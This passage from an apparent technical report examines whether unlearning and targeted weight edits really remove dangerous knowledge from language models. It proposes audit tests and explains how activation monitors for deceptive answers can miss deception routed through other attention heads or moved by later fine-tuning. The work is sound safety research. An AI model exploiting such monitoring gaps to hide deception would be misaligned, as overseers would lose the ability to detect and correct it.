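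The approach requires developers to know what they want to remove before an expensive training run begins, so they cannot apply it to a dangerous capability they discover in a finished model. The tests used models far smaller than current commercial ones and measured how well these models predicted biology text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. Someone could also supply the missing information in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues therefore propose the method as one layer of protection among several.

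### Tests for a targeted edit

A good score on the original questions is compatible with every failure described above, so a targeted edit needs several other tests.

| Test | What to measure | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random locations | The same kind of edit to equally many weights in several random places | The localization adds nothing |
| New wordings and formats | Paraphrases, reversed questions, multiple choice, and recognition of the right answer | The edit blocks only some ways of using the knowledge |
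| Relearning | Performance on some of the removed material after training on the rest | The knowledge was suppressed more than removed |
| Side effects | Similar skills and general ability | The edited weights also serve harmless purposes |
| Alternative routes | A new search for the capability inside the edited model | Other components still support it |

Researchers should compare random and selected locations after equal amounts of removal, since almost any edit looks harmless if it is weak enough. Lee and colleagues handled this by comparing whole trade-off curves. In the experiments on truthfulness, random attention heads sometimes matched selected ones, so it is better to compare against several random sets than just one.

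The format tests should include recognition as well as recall. After Proud and Fram's deepest RMU edits, the models ranked the right completion of a geography fact first only 47% to 60% of the time. But when asked about each candidate answer separately, they gave the true one the highest probability of "yes" for every fact. All these edits had exceeded the limits on side effects, so even heavy damage to the models did not ensure that the knowledge was gone.

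A model's failure to relearn counts as passing the test only if the same training can restore a capability after a different kind of strong edit. Otherwise, the training may have been too weak. Proud and Fram skipped the relearning test for the film-director method because their retraining had not recovered half of what untargeted RMU removed. A relearning test can also make an edit look less effective than it is if the training examples reveal the answers to the test questions, as they did in the experiment with basketball players.

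Researchers can look for alternative routes by repeating the localization on the edited model, as Punzo and colleagues did after deleting their animacy circuit, and by patching or ablating groups of components. Probes can also show whether the old answer is still readable in the model's activations.

All these tests should use the version of the model that the developer will release. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and publish the model with less precise 16-bit ones. In the common bf16 format, rounding can erase a change to a weight if the change is smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's value. In some of Proud and Fram's early Perl experiments, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit model than in the one they had trained. The two tests also used different precision for their calculations, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole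 difference.

### Monitors and audit evidence

The same ambiguity affects monitors, which read a model's activations for signs of dangerous behavior without changing the weights. Suppose a monitor reads one attention head and detects 95% of deceptive answers when the model uses that head to produce them. If every deceptive example in the validation set uses the head, the monitor appears to detect 95% of all deceptive answers. But if the model uses another head in 30% of real cases, leaving no trace in the first, the monitor detects only 0.7 × 95%, or about 67%. Researchers therefore need to validate the monitor on varied examples and ablate the monitored head to check whether the deception continues undetected. A monitor that reads the residual stream after both heads might detect both routes, although the two heads could produce different signals.

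The results from *Navigating by Old Maps* also suggest retesting monitors, especially those that read attention heads, after any further training. That training could move the behavior to other components while the monitored activations still look normal.

Even a strong localization result may not locate the capability an auditor cares about. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on three sets of questions and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the activations of five of the 408 components recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU and slightly more than 100% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The new medical knowledge may not be in those five components, even though an auditor might conclude from these results that it is.

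But the score measured the probability of the reference answer followed by an end-of-text marker. That marker accounted for 89% of the improvement on MMLU and about 60% on PubMedQA. The fine-tuned model was still no better than guessing on MMLU, and it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the PubMedQA questions. The five components accounted for the measured improvement, but much of it came from learning when to stop. On math problems, where the answers were much longer, the top five components recovered only 34% of the improvement.

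The map also helped little in deciding where to train. Asiaee trained small matrices added to the layers containing the highest-ranked attention heads, and compared them with matrices of the same size added to random layers. The selected layers did slightly worse than random ones on math and slightly better on the other two datasets, but the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Asiaee selected the layers using attention heads alone, though most of the top components were MLP blocks, so selecting layers differently from the same map might work better.

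An audit should therefore state what the developer measured and which kind of location the evidence supports. An auditor can check a claim like "Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on these prompts from 80% to 20%." The claim "We removed the part of the model responsible for weapons knowledge" is much stronger and needs the tests in the table above. The auditor should also see the results for settings and locations that the developer tried and rejected, because analysts using different reasonable settings can make conflicting claims about the same model.

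Tests of what the whole model can do should count for more in a release decision than an account of which component does it. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training is not yet enough on its own to support the safety case for an open-weight model. If a developer relies on a targeted edit, the evidence for it applies only to the weights that were tested, so the developer has to repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning.
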